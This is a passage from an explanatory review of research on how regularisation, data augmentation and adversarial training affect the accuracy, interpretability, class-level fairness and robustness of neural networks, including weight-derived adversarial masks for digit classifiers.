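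### Scores that replace people

Tests on people are expensive, so researchers often use sparsity itself as a sign of interpretability. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) checked this practice with an automated score. A language model reads captions of image patches together with a feature's activations and proposes an explanation of the feature. It then predicts the feature's activations on other images from this explanation. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

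They compared three types of sparse autoencoder, each trained on the activations of three vision models for three image datasets. The table shows each type's results, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Type of autoencoder | Share of features active | Average interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ("vanilla") | 50% | 0.26 |
| Top-k | 20% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 |

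The sparsest type of autoencoder scored highest for interpretability, but the type with intermediate sparsity scored far worse than the least sparse one. The types differ in design as well as sparsity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. It does show that a sparser autoencoder isn't always more interpretable. Accurate reconstruction didn't guarantee interpretability either, since every autoencoder, including the lowest-scoring, explained at least 89% of the variance in the activations.

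The automated score is uncertain. Captions lose visual detail, so a low score can result from a poor caption rather than a feature that is hard to interpret. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the score with human answers for only two features. The correlation over 14 images was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

The evidence on mixing images is weaker still. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. *An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI Services* (2024) reports that CutMix and a related method, PuzzleMix, made a model more explainable, but it describes applying them to the test images. This changes the images being explained, so the result can't show whether training on mixed images changes the features.

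### Accuracy

The earlier workshop experiments showed that regularisation can make a bilinear classifier's features cleaner without changing its accuracy. In larger networks, the methods that improve accuracy most do not necessarily simplify the weights.

*Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (Hernández-García and König, 2018) compared augmentation with weight decay and dropout in three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The light augmentation mirrored images and shifted them by up to 10% of their size. The heavier version also rotated, scaled and sheared them, and changed their contrast and brightness. The table shows the average gain over networks trained with none of these methods, as a percentage of the accuracy reached.

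| Augmentation | Without weight decay and dropout | With both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (baseline) | 3.0% |
| Light | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Heavier | 8.7% | 7.9% |

Light augmentation alone helped more than twice as much as weight decay and dropout together, and adding them to light augmentation brought no further gain on average. The 3.0% average leaves out one network on ImageNet for which weight decay and dropout reduced performance by 6.2%. Including it would lower the average to about 1.9%.

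Augmentation improved accuracy while making the weights larger. For one CIFAR-10 network trained without weight decay or dropout, accuracy rose from 89.6% without augmentation to 94.7% with light augmentation and 95.5% with heavier augmentation, while the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) rose from 139 to 154 and 170. Small weights are therefore not a reliable sign that a network generalises well. The experiments did not include an analysis of features, so they don't show whether the more accurate networks were easier to understand.

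*Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2018), a related conference paper by the same researchers, argued that augmentation also adapts better than weight decay and dropout to changes in training set size and network depth. The experiments kept the original settings for weight decay and dropout. When three layers were added to a network trained on CIFAR-10 with light augmentation, accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points without weight decay and dropout and fell by 8.2 points with them. This shows that the old settings didn't suit the deeper network, but not that weight decay and dropout would still do harm after retuning.

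The results for small training sets are more favourable to weight decay and dropout than the researchers' conclusion suggests. The table gives test accuracy after training on 10% of the images.

| Network and dataset | Neither | Weight decay and dropout | Light augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 61.0% | 67.2% | 78.3% | 76.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 60.4% | 70.7% | 79.2% | 76.0% |
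| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | 26.1% | 33.8% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 23.7% | 34.1% | 39.2% | 36.7% |

Hernández-García and König concluded that weight decay and dropout were "even detrimental" when data were scarce, but they compared each network's accuracy with what the same method achieved on the full dataset. In networks trained without augmentation on 10% of the images, weight decay and dropout raised accuracy in all four cases, by between 6 and 11 percentage points. With only 1% of the images, they lowered it in all four cases. Augmentation was still the better choice at 10%, and adding weight decay and dropout to it usually lowered accuracy.

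### Gains and losses for different classes

Average accuracy can hide losses for particular classes. If an augmentation raises accuracy by 2 points for nine classes and lowers it by 10 points for the tenth, the average still rises by 0.8 points. Such losses are plausible because a change that is harmless for one class can remove the information needed to identify another. For example, a random crop may leave a large animal recognisable but cut a small one out of the picture.

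According to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found in 2022 that common augmentations such as cropping and colour changes can make a network do well on some ImageNet classes and poorly on others. The 2023 paper examines this bias for mixed images and proposes a way to search for augmentations that cause less of it.

*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) tests another remedy on five datasets. It measures the problem by how much augmentation widens the gap between the most and least accurate classes, and reports that its method reduces this widening. This measure can miss changes in the accuracy of the other classes.

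Bilinear classifiers could help explain such losses because each class has its own eigenvectors. For instance, rotation broadened the features of the digit 5 but should barely affect those of a round 0. One could train a classifier with increasing rotation and check whether the digits whose features change most also gain or lose the most accuracy.

### Attacks built from the weights

Pearce and colleagues used their eigenvectors to build adversarial masks, fixed patterns that, when added to many different images, make a network misclassify them. Attackers usually find such patterns by running the network repeatedly and adjusting the pattern, but Pearce and colleagues needed only the network's weights.

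Adding an eigenvector for "three" to an image would also activate overlapping eigenvectors for other digits, so the researchers took ten leading eigenvectors and calculated a mask that has a dot product of 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. Suppose two templates on two pixels are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding the first template to an image raises the two dot products by 1 and 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead raises them by 1 and 0. The negative second entry cancels the overlap, but the mask no longer looks like the template. The masks for MNIST didn't resemble digits either, even when the eigenvectors did.

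The earlier attack on outer pixels used a mask of this kind, restricted to the border patterns that an unregularised network had overfitted. Training with noise should largely prevent that attack by removing the border weights. But masks covering the whole image still worked on a network trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15. They lowered accuracy significantly more than randomly shuffled versions of the same masks, and made the network misclassify more images as the target digit. Shuffling keeps the pixel values, so the extra damage came from their arrangement.

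A linear model with output w · x shows why a network can tolerate random noise but remain vulnerable to a chosen pattern. Noise with standard deviation 0.15 on each of 784 pixels has a typical length of 0.15 × √784 = 4.2, but it changes the output by only about 0.15|w| because most of it is at right angles to w. A pattern in the same direction as w causes the same change with a length of 0.15, which is 1/28 as long. Noise training lowers this sensitivity by shrinking w, but any network that responds to its input must remain somewhat sensitive.

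Clean features therefore don't guarantee robustness. The border attack exploited accidents of training, while the attack on the noise-trained network could use the same directions that the network needs to recognise a 3. The experiments don't show how much training with noise protected the network, because one attack changed only the border and the other changed the whole image. Applying identical masks to both networks would measure this protection.

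### Adversarial training and the number of features

Superposition may also link features to robustness. If many features share the same units, a small change to the input might disturb several of them at once. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that superposition could make networks vulnerable to such changes, which implies that adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction by counting effective features with sparse autoencoders, as they had done for dropout. They varied the strength of the adversarial training, the width of the network and the number of classes, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

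Adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features and sometimes reduced it:

- On tasks with two classes, the number rose to as much as double. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%.
- In networks with one hidden layer of 8 units, it fell whatever the number of classes. With 512 units, it rose even for ten classes.
- In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. This late growth disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

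Bereska and colleagues explain the pattern by capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some features. Spare capacity may play a similar role under dropout, but several results don't fit this explanation well. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it. The feature count also depends on how well the sparse autoencoder works, so it is more reliable for comparing similar networks than as an absolute number.

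Adversarial training didn't always reduce the number of features, which weakens the explanation that adversarially trained networks often seem easier to interpret only because they have fewer features. These networks might instead replace obscure shortcuts with a larger number of patterns that people recognise, but the experiments didn't measure interpretability.

### Does a simpler picture explain the network better?

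Regularisation may only make a network look simpler. Explanations based on the improved pictures may be no more faithful to what the network computes. This is a serious concern for methods that approximate a network, because an attractive approximation can leave out important behaviour.

A bilinear layer's eigenvectors together reproduce its output exactly, with or without regularisation. A stray pixel in an eigenvector is therefore part of the computation, and if adding noise during training removes it, the network computes something different. Pearce and colleagues could therefore use the eigenvectors to explain why their classifier mistook a 2 for a 7. The digit's flat top and steep diagonal matched the leading eigenvector for 7 better than those for 2, which respond to more curved strokes.

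But if regularisation changes the network, we can't use the cleaner version to explain the original. An engineer who wants to know why an existing network fails has to study that network's untidy features rather than those of a retrained substitute.

Exactness also requires all the eigenvectors, and a person will look at only a few. Here regularisation can make the explanation more faithful in a measurable way. If a reader ignores the terms with small eigenvalues, the resulting error in a digit's score is at most

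largest ignored |λ| × |x|²

where x is the embedded image. For an image of length 5 and a largest ignored eigenvalue of 0.02, the error can't exceed 0.5. If weight decay reduces that eigenvalue to 0.002 and leaves the leading ones unchanged, the limit falls to 0.05. The limit holds for every image of that length, including one with ink in a corner, whereas test accuracy covers only the images in the test set.

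The same limit does not apply to the conclusions a person draws from the pictures. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning. An eigenvector that combines four unrelated patterns contributes to the exact formula in the same way as one that represents a single stroke.

In deep language models, the eigenvectors still describe a bilinear layer exactly for any chosen output direction, but the explanation also depends on how that direction is chosen. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders. For most of the resulting features, two eigenvectors predicted the activation well, with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. However, how simple the computation looked depended on the autoencoder's training. Training an autoencoder 16 times as long, with the language model's weights unchanged, raised the average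 correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but reduced the autoencoder's reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15.
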